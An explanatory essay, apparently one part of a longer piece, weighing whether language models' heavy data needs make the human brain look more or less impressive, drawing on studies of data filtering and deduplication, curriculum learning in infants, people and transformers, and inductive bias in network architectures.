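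The brain's complexity and efficiency are only weak evidence that it is finely tuned, as Daniel Kokotajlo explains in a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk. A brain ten times larger would need far more energy and would make moving and being born harder. Evolution would therefore favour clever shortcuts that keep the brain small, even if a big, simple brain could do everything ours does. Kokotajlo adds that most of the brain's complexity may exist to make us want what evolution favours, such as having children, rather than to make us capable.

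The stew example also shows a gap in the argument. A little more salt makes no difference, but ten times as much would make the stew inedible. Only a small range of the possible amounts is acceptable, but within that range the exact amount hardly matters. The same could be true of the brain's settings. The first three premises suggest, at most, that these settings are rare among all the possible ones, which is enough to call the brain "unusually well set". To call it finely tuned, we would also need evidence that small departures from those settings do harm.

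### How the evidence should change a belief

The fifth premise is about what we believe about brains, since building language models did not change brains themselves. Under Bayes' rule, the size of a reasonable change in belief depends on what you believed beforehand and on how much more likely the new evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose that before language models existed, someone thought it 50 per cent likely that people learn language exceptionally efficiently. They also thought it 60 per cent likely that the ability to converse is rare, meaning that only something very like a brain can learn it. Then engineers build a machine that converses well but needs 100,000 times as much text as a child. All the numbers in this example, including the chances in the table, are invented.

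| What happened | The claim it bears on | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine learned to converse | Conversation is a rare ability | 10% | 60% |
| It needed vastly more text than a child | People learn language exceptionally efficiently | 80% | 20% |

For simplicity, each fact bears on only one claim. Bayes' rule then gives:

probability that the ability is rare = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.06 / 0.30 = 20%

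probability that people are exceptionally efficient = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 80%

Evidence from the same machine has lowered one estimate from 60 to 20 per cent and raised the other from 50 to 80. So a person can consistently accept much of both the case for thinking less of the brain and the case for thinking more of it. Whether the brain is more impressive overall depends on how much that person values rarity relative to efficiency, which Bayes' rule cannot settle.

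The argument should change some people's views more than others. Someone who was already 95 per cent sure that people learn exceptionally efficiently would rise only to about 99 per cent. The change should be largest for people who expected intelligent machines to be easy to build, as many did. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, cites a 1958 *New York Times* report that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a computer that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work that a man can do within twenty years.

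Mitchell thinks such predictions fail because "we are largely unconscious of the complexity of our own thought processes". She quotes another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, who wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". On this view, researchers learned from trying to build AI how much the brain was doing without their noticing. That is close to the fifth premise, but Mitchell drew the lesson from what machines could not do. In 2021, one of her examples of the hardest challenges was carrying on a conversation. Machines can now converse, so for language the argument has to depend on how much data they needed to learn to do so.

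The estimate also depends on what people expect of early machines. Someone who expects the first machine to do any task to be wasteful would give an 80 per cent chance that it needs huge amounts of text, whether or not people are exceptionally efficient. Their estimate that people are exceptionally efficient should therefore stay at 50 per cent. The first steam engines wasted nearly all the energy in their coal, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that horses were exceptionally efficient.

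Our estimate of the brain could also fall again as models improve. Patel argued in his essay that even after pretraining, models need far more data than an educated person to pick up a new skill. Ou reports an exception in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, based on a test in which models play a board game ten times. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially with practice, and they improve almost as much as people do. They had already been trained immensely before they saw the game, so the gap in total data remains. But if models come to improve this much with practice at most new skills, the third premise will hold only for training as a whole.

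### Other explanations

The third premise may compare unlike things. A newborn's brain, unlike an untrained network, has a long evolutionary history behind it. Counting the words that a child hears leaves out that history, along with everything the child sees and touches. Defenders can fairly reply that the fourth premise already claims the brain has a good evolved starting point. But if evolution was the brain's equivalent of pretraining, that starting point may be excellent and still have taken a lot to produce, and how little data the brain needs depends partly on whether we start counting at birth or earlier.

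The fourth premise may credit the brain with other people's work. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) proposes that the human brain has a built-in bias for interpreting and applying instructions. Even under this hypothesis, culture helped produce the bias, and instructions are useful only if somebody has something to teach. A child who learns long division in a few weeks is using a method that other people invented, with examples that a teacher chose and ordered, so much of the data selection took place outside the child's brain. Infinite Faculty's *What cognitive science can learn from AI* also shifts attention from the brain's design, and puts the scale and richness of learning experiences first among AI's lessons for the study of the mind.

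The brain's size may also explain why it learns more from each example than AI models do. Larger networks generally learn more per example, and the brain has far more synapses than any model is known to have parameters. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that nobody has found any "architecture magic" in the human brain, and that it increasingly looks like an enlarged version of other primates' brains. If size accounts for most of the difference, then evolution found one important setting, size, and the rest of the brain's design may be fairly ordinary.

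As for the second premise, engineers may search for so long because they lack a theory that matches architectures to data. A guest in a dark hotel room can take minutes to find the light switch even if it is right beside the door. Similarly, the engineers' long search is poor evidence that good settings are rare. If they develop such a theory, they may find that good settings are common and that evolution did not need to be especially precise to find some of them.

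## How the choice of data shapes learning

The argument for a higher opinion of the brain starts from the claim that a learner's results depend heavily on its data. Researchers can test this in machines by training identical networks on different data. They can't raise the same child in two different ways, so the evidence about people is less direct, but several recent experiments gave people and networks the same lessons and compared what they learned.

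### How engineers prepare training text

Most of the text that language models learn from comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of the archive is menus, spam and duplicate pages, so engineers clean it in stages. *AICC* (2025) lists a typical sequence. First, a program computes a short code, or hash, from the text of each page and deletes exact copies, which have identical hashes. A second program identifies each page's language, and engineers keep the languages they need. Simple rules then remove low-quality pages, and lists of banned addresses and keywords remove unsafe ones.

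The last step is to remove near-copies, such as a news story that appears on two sites under different headlines. Comparing every page with every other is impractical. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the language model of that name, reports that 12.7 billion documents remained after exact copies were deleted, which would make about 80 billion billion pairs.

A method called MinHash avoids most of these comparisons. In the version that *FineWeb2* (2025) describes, the program lists every run of five consecutive words in a page. A formula turns each run into an effectively random number, and the program records the smallest one. If two pages have 80 per cent of their runs in common, there is also an 80 per cent chance that their smallest numbers match. The program repeats this with 112 formulas and sorts the results into 14 groups of eight. It treats two pages as near-copies if all eight numbers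 match in at least one group. If *s* is the share of runs that two pages have in common, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

This is 92 per cent for pages that share 80 per cent of their runs, but only 5 per cent for pages that share half.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds a stricter check, based on how many edits would turn one page into the other. When two pages are similar enough, the program keeps the one from the better source. The developers accept that the program will delete some pages by mistake, because they want it fast enough to rerun whenever they find new data. They also search the training text for passages from the tests they will use to evaluate the model, since a model that had read the answers could score well from memory.

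Engineers must then decide how much computer code, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and other kinds of text to use. They find good proportions by training many small models on different mixtures. *Olmix* (2026) describes a procedure that began with 24 kinds of text and up to 64 trial models. Whenever the developers added, revised or split a source, the best proportions could change. After one series of changes, the total had reached 216 trial models, even though the procedure reused as much of the earlier mixture as it could. The second premise of the argument refers to this long search.

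### The same network on different data

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) trained more than 500 models to compare several ways of choosing training text. The most successful method took practice questions from standard tests and kept the web pages that most resembled them. Models trained on those pages needed about a fifth of the computing power to match models trained on the whole pool of pages. That pool had already been lightly cleaned, so the full benefit of selection may be larger.

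Choosing pages that resemble a test could raise scores on that test without improving the model more generally. The researchers therefore also chose pages by their resemblance to 39 other tests, and the resulting models still matched or beat earlier methods on the original ones. This kind of selection seems to improve models generally, though the abilities the researchers targeted improved most.

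Some stages of data cleaning matter more than others. *CuraWeb* (2026) changed one stage at a time and kept everything else constant. Performance dropped when the developers left out a deduplication step or sampled pages evenly instead of favouring good and varied ones. Removing the filter that used a trained model to judge quality made little difference to performance. Its main benefit was letting the developers keep about twice as much good text.

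The 2025 comparison also found that larger models do better with looser filters. The best share of the text to keep rose from 3 per cent in small training runs to 30 per cent in runs a thousand times larger. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked what happens if this trend continues. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter required only that a page contain at least two common English words, such as "the" or "with", and kept half of the sample. The strictest kept 2 per cent. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times.

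The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw sample, however long they trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the raw sample, even though it included spam. They even benefited from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a shuffled page about France can still help because it contains "Paris", provided the model is large enough to keep shuffled text separate from real sentences. But they expect false statements to do harm, since a model that reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France will presumably learn it.

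Filtering is still useful today. The researchers estimate that training on the whole raw archive would beat a standard filter only at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. But their findings change what the first premise can mean. Good selection lets a learner get further with limited time and capacity, but a big enough learner with enough time can do without much of it. A child has a very large brain but limited waking hours, and cannot live through them a hundred times, so selection could still matter a great deal for children.

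### Difficult examples and learnable ones

A filter checks each page once, before training begins. Researchers can also choose examples by difficulty. In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Ben Sorscher and colleagues used a trained network to group similar photographs, and ranked a photograph as more difficult the farther it was from the centre of its group. They could discard the easiest photographs, about 20 per cent of ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, without making a network trained on the rest less accurate.

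The theory also predicts that the best examples to keep depend on how much data there is. Someone with plenty of examples should keep the difficult ones, since the easy ones mostly repeat each other. Someone with few examples should keep the easy ones, which convey the general pattern. Schools order their lessons in roughly the same way, starting with easy material and moving to harder material as students learn more.

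The trouble with difficult examples is that some are difficult because they are wrong. No amount of study will help a network predict that a photograph of a dog has the label "teapot". Sören Mindermann and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022). They first train a second network, the reference model, on separate data. Each example then gets a score:

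learnability = current loss − reference model's loss

The current loss is the error of the network being trained. The reference model's loss estimates the error that would remain after learning. A high score means the network gets the example wrong now but could learn to get it right.

Suppose a network is learning to name animals, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the label. The probabilities below are invented.

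| Photograph | Probability now | Current loss | Reference model's probability | Reference model's loss | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat, labelled "cat" | 95% | 0.05 | 97% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| A dog, labelled "teapot" | 2% | 3.91 | 2.5% | 3.69 | 0.22 |
| An okapi, labelled "okapi" | 10% | 2.30 | 80% | 0.22 | 2.08 |

We would pick the mislabelled dog if we chose the picture with the highest current loss, but the okapi if we used the learnability score. However, *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) explains that unusual examples also score low, because both models get them wrong. If the reference model had never learned to recognise okapis, a good photograph of one would score low, much like the mislabelled dog.

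Mindermann and colleagues reported that on a collection of clothing photographs from the web, many of them mislabeled, their method needed 18 times fewer training steps than choosing pictures at random. Later results were mixed. *No Train No Gain* (2023) tried the method on language models with a fixed budget of computing time and found that it had no advantage over ordinary training with a well-chosen schedule of step sizes. The next year, Talfan Evans and colleagues at Google DeepMind scored whole batches of captioned images together and reported needing up to 13 times fewer steps. Choosing data by learnability seems to help most where the data are messy and less where engineers have already cleaned them. It also requires a model that has already learned much of the material, and training that model takes computing time too.

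### What infants see and what they look at

A baby's experience changes in an orderly way as the baby grows, even though nobody filters it in advance. In *From faces to hands* (2016), Caitlin Fausey, Swapnaa Jayaraman and Linda Smith put small head cameras on 34 infants aged one month to two years and recorded 143 hours of everyday scenes. The youngest infants had faces in view much of the time. Older ones saw fewer faces and more hands, usually holding something, which showed them what people do with objects.

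In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023), Saber Sheybani and colleagues tested whether the order in which infants' views change helps learning. They trained networks on head-camera recordings from infants of different ages, and the networks learned best when they started with recordings from the youngest. The researchers traced the benefit to how slow and simple those scenes are. A three-month-old cannot crawl and so sees the same few things for a long time.

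Dupoux and colleagues describe a similar idea about the body. Babies are short-sighted, and their muscles tend to move together, so they have less to see and fewer movements to control. These limits may work as a curriculum by making the early problems smaller. What infants encounter also determines which abilities they keep. Six-month-olds can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost some sensitivity to monkey faces. They also become less sensitive to the sounds of languages they don't hear.

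Infants also choose what to look at. In *The Goldilocks Effect* (2012), Celeste Kidd, Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin showed seven- and eight-month-olds sequences of events, such as objects appearing from behind boxes. A statistical model estimated how surprising each event was, given the earlier events in the sequence. Infants were more likely to keep watching when an event was moderately surprising than when it was very predictable or very surprising.

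This resembles choosing by learnability, since a learner gains little from what it already knows or from noise. But Kidd and colleagues measured surprise, which corresponds only to the current loss, and a moderately surprising event may still teach an infant nothing. Francesco Poli and colleagues came closer to measuring learnability in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning* (2020). They estimated how much eight-month-olds could learn from each event in a sequence and found that infants were more likely to look away when there was little left to learn. Infants do this without a reference model that somebody else trained beforehand.

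Infants can produce their own data once they can handle objects. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015) showed 11-month-olds a toy that seemed to pass through a wall or to hang in mid-air. When the infants were then given the toy, those who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it on the table, while those who had seen it float tended to drop it. They appeared to be testing the property that had surprised them.

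Dupoux and colleagues want machines that can choose their own training data. They point out that systems that learn by observation have no built-in way to decide which data would be useful next. Systems that learn by acting generate their own data, but they often need enormous numbers of attempts to learn simple things. The proposed design has one part for each kind of learning and a controller that switches between them and selects the data, which engineers do now. An outer process modelled on evolution would shape the controller and set the starting states of the two learning parts. This is a research plan, so it is not yet known whether such a machine would learn like a child.

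### Teaching and culture

Other people choose much of what a child learns from, and some other animals teach too. Adult meerkats let their young practise on dead prey before live prey, such as scorpions, which might kill a beginner. Experienced chimpanzees hand tools to novices who are learning to fish for termites. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, give these as natural examples of a curriculum, alongside the way schools order their material.

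Culture also selects what each generation learns from, and can do so without a teacher. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2008), Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith asked people to learn an invented language for coloured shapes that moved in different ways. Each person then named a set of shapes, including some they had never seen, and the next person learned from those answers, mistakes included. The languages became easier to learn over ten generations.

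At first, people used fewer and fewer different words, which made the languages easy to learn but not very useful. In a second experiment, before passing a language on, the researchers removed any word that had come to have several meanings. The languages then developed regular parts for colour, shape and motion, so that a learner could name a new combination correctly. None of the participants was trying to design a language, but words that they couldn't remember or work out didn't reach the next person.

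If real languages have changed in the same way, children and language models both learn from data that earlier children's brains have already filtered. A grammar that is easy to learn presumably helps both somewhat, although it has adapted to people.

### People and transformers on the same task

A student whose French vocabulary worksheets always print the answer somewhere on the page could learn the words, or learn only where to find the answers. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, built a task with the same two options and gave it to transformers and, over several experiments, to 530 people.

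Each screen showed a ring of pictures alternating with numbers, and one more picture in the middle. The correct answer was the number three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. Nobody told the participants this rule. They could work it out from the feedback or memorise the number that went with each picture.

In the first experiment, four groups of 30 people practised with different amounts of repetition. Every picture was equally likely to appear for the group with the most varied practice, while one picture came up in about 92 per cent of trials for the group with the most repetitive practice. All the groups did similarly well in practice. The researchers then tested them on new pictures, which required the rule, and on old pictures with the answer missing from the ring, which required memory. Guessing would score about 10 per cent.

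| Learner and practice | New pictures (rule) | Old pictures (memory) |
|---|---|---|
| People, varied | 86% | 7% |
| People, repetitive | 17% | 97% |
| Transformers, varied | about 100% | chance |
| Transformers, repetitive | about 10% | about 100% |

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) had already shown this kind of effect in machines. The new result is that people respond to the same change in much the same way. Hardly anyone in the first experiment learned both the rule and the answers. But when the researchers made half the trials varied and half repetitive, 17 of 50 people and about 31 of 50 transformers learned both.

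This is good evidence that the choice of data affects learning in people as well as in machines, at least on a small artificial task. Every group got the same amount of practice, so the differences came from which pictures appeared and how often.

The order of the trials affected people and transformers differently. The researchers presented either all the varied trials first or all the repetitive ones first. People who began with the varied trials did better on the rule and no worse on memory. Transformers failed to learn both strategies in either order, because they lost the first as they acquired the second.

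### Rules before exceptions

In a study published in November 2026, Rubruck and colleagues give a reason why order matters. They asked 207 people to sort drawings of bugs into good and bad. The eight kinds of bug differed in their wings, antennae and body pattern. A rule about a single feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six kinds, and the other two were exceptions. Everyone saw each kind equally often over 240 trials, but one group saw no exceptions at first and then more and more of them. Another group saw the opposite order, and a third saw the exceptions mixed in evenly throughout.

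When the exceptions came late, 65 per cent of people ended up using the rule and the exceptions together, compared with 44 per cent when the exceptions were evenly mixed in and 19 per cent when they came early. The researchers also trained one small network on each person's exact sequence of trials. The corresponding figures for the networks were 51, 41 and 29 per cent.

The researchers' explanation is that both kinds of learner start with a rule that is too simple. A network that sorts by wings alone soon stops representing the antennae and body pattern, and then has trouble learning that they matter. Introducing exceptions gradually helps it recover those features. The researchers call this "curriculum unlearning".

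If they are right, the curriculum should help most when a learner starts with an oversimplified view. They tested this with another 1,027 people, who first practised on different bugs. Some learned a rule about one feature, and others learned a rule that combined two. Both groups then did the original task. The curriculum raised the share who mastered the rule and the exceptions from 42 to 79 per cent among people who had practised on one feature, and from 51 to 73 per cent among those who had practised on two. The networks showed a similar difference, which disappeared when the researchers prevented the networks' internal representations from changing.

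The networks resembled people in the first experiment partly because the researchers chose the networks' step size and noise to match people's average accuracy. The second experiment is a better test, since they kept those settings. The curriculum still helped the networks less than it helped people. The researchers could look inside the networks, but they could only infer from reaction times which features people were attending to.

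Other networks have gained much more from a schedule. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained small transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples they were shown. When one task made up 90 per cent of the training at first and its share fell gradually to half, all 100 transformers learned to handle new strings. When the tasks were split evenly throughout, only 22 of 100 did, and most of the others appeared to have memorised the training examples.

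Order helped these transformers but not those in the picture task. One likely reason is that Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield switched completely from one kind of trial to the other, whereas the other two studies kept including earlier material. People coped with the complete switch if the varied trials came first, but they can forget too. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues taught people and networks one task, then a second, and retested them on the first. When the second task resembled the first, both people and networks learned it more easily but then did worse on the first.

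A curriculum that suits one learner may not suit another. Some of what looks like better data selection in people depends on the brain's ability to keep an old skill while learning a new one, which is part of its solution architecture.

### An AI that chooses experiments

People who choose experiments are also selecting data, because the choice determines what evidence they will see. Choosing experiments used to be a clear example of something that engineers did and machines did not. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at this task on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. The AI or the expert only described each experiment and interpreted the result. The same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so programming skill made little difference.

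The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to read up on the field first. The best human attempt at each problem served as the standard. Every attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, meaning it typically reached the same score with less than half the computing. This figure is imprecise because there were only eight problems, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 for the AI and $9,123 for an expert.

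The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much the results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. The AI models also benefited from a clear score after each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four of the problems, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop.

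Among 540 of the AI models' final submissions, none contained a component that was new to the research literature. The same was true of the human submissions.

Choosing which problems to work on is a different skill, and AI is worse at it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Matching what people did next is an imperfect measure of good judgement, because a better idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss.

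TasteVal is strong evidence that choosing data well does not require a brain. It weakens the fourth premise of the argument if that premise relies on experts' deliberate choices. It is much less informative about infants, whose curiosity guides their learning before they have read anything. Opus 5.5, by contrast, learned from an enormous amount of text, including research by people who had already found out which experiments tend to be worth running.

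### Brain or surroundings

A child's brain clearly selects some of the data it learns from. When a baby looks away from a dull display, or drops a toy that seemed to float, its brain is choosing what to learn from next. What a baby sees early on is harder to attribute to its brain. A newborn sees a lot of faces partly because it can't move around on its own and adults keep leaning over it.

How much children need other people to choose what they learn from depends on the skill. In *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village* (2020), Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson analysed day-long recordings of ten children under about three in southern Mexico. Adults rarely spoke to these children directly, yet the children seemed to start babbling, talking and combining words at around the usual ages. The sample is small and the milestones are coarse. But the results suggest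 that children can learn to talk without adults carefully choosing what they hear, whereas nobody learns calculus by overhearing it.

It is reasonable to credit the human brain in general for good teaching, since teachers have brains too. By the same reasoning, the brain deserves part of the credit for every language model's success, because people wrote the pages in Common Crawl and engineers cleaned them. If only the learner's own choices count, a language model gets almost no credit for its pretraining data, and a child gets credit for being curious but not for going to school.

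Researchers could separate the two more directly by giving a network the data that a child's own choices produced. If the network learned as well as the child, the child's advantage would lie in the data. Sheybani and colleagues took a step towards this by training networks on recordings of what babies saw. But a recording only partly replaces direct experience, because the learner can't try something else and see what happens.

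## How architecture and built-in assumptions shape learning

The first premise of the case for thinking more highly of the brain is about solution architecture as well as data. Data alone can't determine what a learner concludes. The same taxi rides fit more than one pricing rule perfectly, and the network's inductive bias determined which one it learned.

### Why every learner needs a bias

An enormous number of rules can fit the same data. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained networks to give a yes-or-no answer to inputs made of seven binary digits. There are 2⁷, or 128, possible inputs. If a learner sees the right answers for 64 of them, the other 64 answers could still be anything, so 2⁶⁴ rules (about 18 billion billion) fit the examples perfectly. A learner with no bias would pick one of these rules at random and do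 no better than chance on the inputs it hadn't seen.

In the 1990s David Wolpert and others proved the no-free-lunch theorem. Under this theorem, if every logically possible problem counts equally, every learner does on average no better or worse than guessing on cases it hasn't seen.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with an example in which you predict, on each of three mornings, whether your oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. Any method of prediction will make no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Expecting today's oatmeal to be like yesterday's is therefore no better, averaged over the eight sequences, than expecting the opposite.

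The theorem shows that no method relying on data alone can work for every problem, so every learner needs an inductive bias. It doesn't show that all learners are equally good in practice, because it counts every sequence equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the past then carries no information about the future.

Real problems are far from a random sample of the possible ones. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but no short program can print the results of a million coin tosses. The length of the shortest program that produces some data is called its Kolmogorov complexity. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that nearly all possible datasets resemble the coin tosses, whereas real ones have a lot of structure that a program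 can compress.

Experiments have also found that neural networks are biased towards simplicity. The language model GPT-3 gave higher probabilities to number sequences with simple formulas, and even language models with random, untrained parameters favoured simple sequences. In another experiment, researchers rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertisement clicks and flight delays into pictures, then used them to train networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned patterns that held for new data, although the tables had no spatial structure.

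A mild bias towards simplicity suits many problems and seems easy to get, but it isn't guaranteed. Mingard and colleagues changed how widely the starting weights varied in one type of network. The network strongly favoured simple rules when the spread was narrow, and did so less when the spread was eight times as wide. Both versions learned their 64 examples perfectly, but when the true rule was simple, the one with the wider spread made many more mistakes on the other 64 inputs. In a network whose units used a different formula for their output, the spread barely affected the preference for simple rules, so how much a setting matters can depend on the rest of the design.

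### A million weights or nine

A stronger bias can save a great deal of learning if it suits the problem. Consider a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which a computer stores as 1,024 numbers. The first layer of a network turns these into another 1,024 numbers for the next layer to use. In a fully connected layer, every output has its own connection to every input:

1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights

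A convolution filter can do a similar job with 3 × 3 = 9 weights. The filter covers a patch of nine pixels, multiplies each pixel by its own weight and adds the results to get one output. Then it moves along by one pixel and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the whole picture.

Suppose the three weights on the left of the filter are −1, the three in the middle are 0 and the three on the right are 1. On a patch of uniform brightness, the positive and negative weights cancel and the output is 0. If the left side of the patch is black (0) and the right side is white (1), the output is 3. These nine weights can therefore detect the left edge of a white object anywhere in the picture.

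A fully connected layer could do exactly the same calculation as the filter, but training would have to set 1,039,740 of its weights to zero and make the other 8,836 repeat the same nine values across the picture. Nothing in the layer's structure makes this pattern likely, so it would have to learn to detect an edge in the top left corner separately from an edge in the middle.

Using a filter means assuming that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. Photographs mostly fit these assumptions, since a cat's ear looks like an ear wherever it appears in the image. A control panel fits less well if it has several identical red lights whose meaning depends on their position, because the filter gives the same output for all of them.

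The assumptions also fail if someone scrambles the pixels of every picture in the same way. A fully connected layer would learn just as well, because it never used which pixels were neighbours, but the filter would be combining unrelated pixels. Real networks have many filters and several layers, and the later layers can recover some positional information and compare distant parts of a picture.

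### Settings that can ruin training

Some networks learn nothing from good data because their starting weights are wrong. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) describes a 30-layer network that failed to learn when its random starting weights were set by a popular method, but learned with a corrected one. The popular method had worked for a 22-layer network. *On weight initialization in deep neural networks* (2017) explains that with the popular method, the variance of the signals, a measure of how much they differ from one another, roughly halves at each layer. By the thirtieth layer it is about 250 times smaller than at the twenty-second, which may leave too little to learn from.

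Hanin and Rolnick (2018) proved in *How to Start Training* that engineers can prevent this by giving the starting weights a variance of 2 divided by the number of connections into each unit. The old recipe used 1 instead of 2, so a factor of two can determine whether a deep enough network learns at all.

They also studied a related failure, in which signal strength varies wildly from one random start to another. This can happen in fully connected networks, but they proved that it never happens in residual networks, where each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, as long as the starting weights have the right variance. So a better architecture can make a network less sensitive to its random starting weights.

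The step size must still be chosen carefully in the largest models. *Predictable Scale* (2025) trained 120 language models from scratch with different step sizes and batch sizes (the amount of data the program uses for each adjustment), and concluded that success depends heavily on both. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) searched for good settings by trying a series of step sizes, each about 41 per cent larger than the last, with batch sizes that doubled each time. If the best result was at the edge of the range, the researchers extended the range and tried again. They then used the results from small models to predict good settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters.

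Formulas can shorten this search. In one that *Predictable Scale* calls universal, the best batch size depends mainly on the amount of data, and the best step size depends on both the amount of data and the size of the model. But *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model published in November, found that such formulas depend strongly on the data used to measure the loss. Its own experiments pointed to a step size about 60 per cent larger than another developer's formula predicted, even after a rough correction for differences in training. Engineers still search, as the second premise claims, but they can do much of it on small models.

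### When the architecture matters less

Different architectures can reach similar results, especially with plenty of data. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained transformers to recognise photographs without the usual convolutional layers. The transformers did slightly worse than convolutional networks of a similar size when trained on about 1.3 million photographs, but as well or better when trained on up to 300 million. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind showed that convolutional networks could also match transformers when trained with similar computing power on billions of pictures.

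Architecture can matter surprisingly little for language too, even with less data. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) trained an LSTM on 8.6 million words that parents had said to their children. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between when it predicts the next one, was 19.75. The best transformer that other researchers had trained on the same text scored 19.69. For comparison, a simple method based on counting short sequences of words scored 24.4.

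These comparisons probably understate how much architecture matters, because they include only successful designs and leave out the many that researchers tried and abandoned. The photograph results also show only that a learner can make up for a weaker bias with more data. That is not much help to a child, who would need more than 14 years to look at 300 million photographs at one a second for 16 hours a day.

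### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives the best-known argument against relying on built-in knowledge. Its author, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power have beaten methods based on human expertise. Many chess researchers had tried to program their understanding of the game into computers, and were dismayed when a computer using massive search beat Kasparov. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with programs that used search and learned from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

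According to Sutton, building in knowledge always helps in the short term, which is why researchers find it satisfying, but it eventually holds progress back. He thinks researchers should build in only general methods for discovering things, so that AI can "discover like we can" rather than contain "what we have discovered".

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* a week later. His essay, *A Better Lesson*, argues that human ingenuity has moved to other parts of the work. People designed convolution so that networks wouldn't have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. They also choose an architecture for each problem, design the training, and collect and label the examples. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work and credit the machine with learning by itself.

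Brooks also thinks vision networks make mistakes because they lack certain built-in abilities. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red, and they see the sign as red in most kinds of light. A network receives only pixel values, which change with the lighting, and tens of millions of pictures were not enough for it to learn to identify the real colours.

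Sutton and Brooks disagree less than they seem to, because Sutton is describing which methods win as computers get faster, while Brooks is counting everything that people contribute to a successful system. Sutton also mentions convolution as one of the few assumptions that modern vision systems keep. Vision transformers support Sutton's view, since they dropped much of what people had built into convolutional networks, although they still divide each picture into patches and start by treating every patch the same way. The work people do to filter and mix training text supports Brooks's view.

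The bitter lesson is also weaker evidence about brains than about machines. Sutton says that researchers went wrong by planning as if their computing power would stay constant, in which case human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. A child can't switch to a much faster brain when a problem is too hard. Sutton's argument therefore gives us, if anything, some reason to expect evolution to have built knowledge into brains.

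### What babies seem to know

Developmental psychologists think babies have several biases. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) mentions tendencies to recognise and track objects and to look for causes. Some researchers, most prominently Elizabeth Spelke, believe that babies start with a small amount of "core knowledge", for example that objects hold together, continue to exist when hidden and can't pass through one another.

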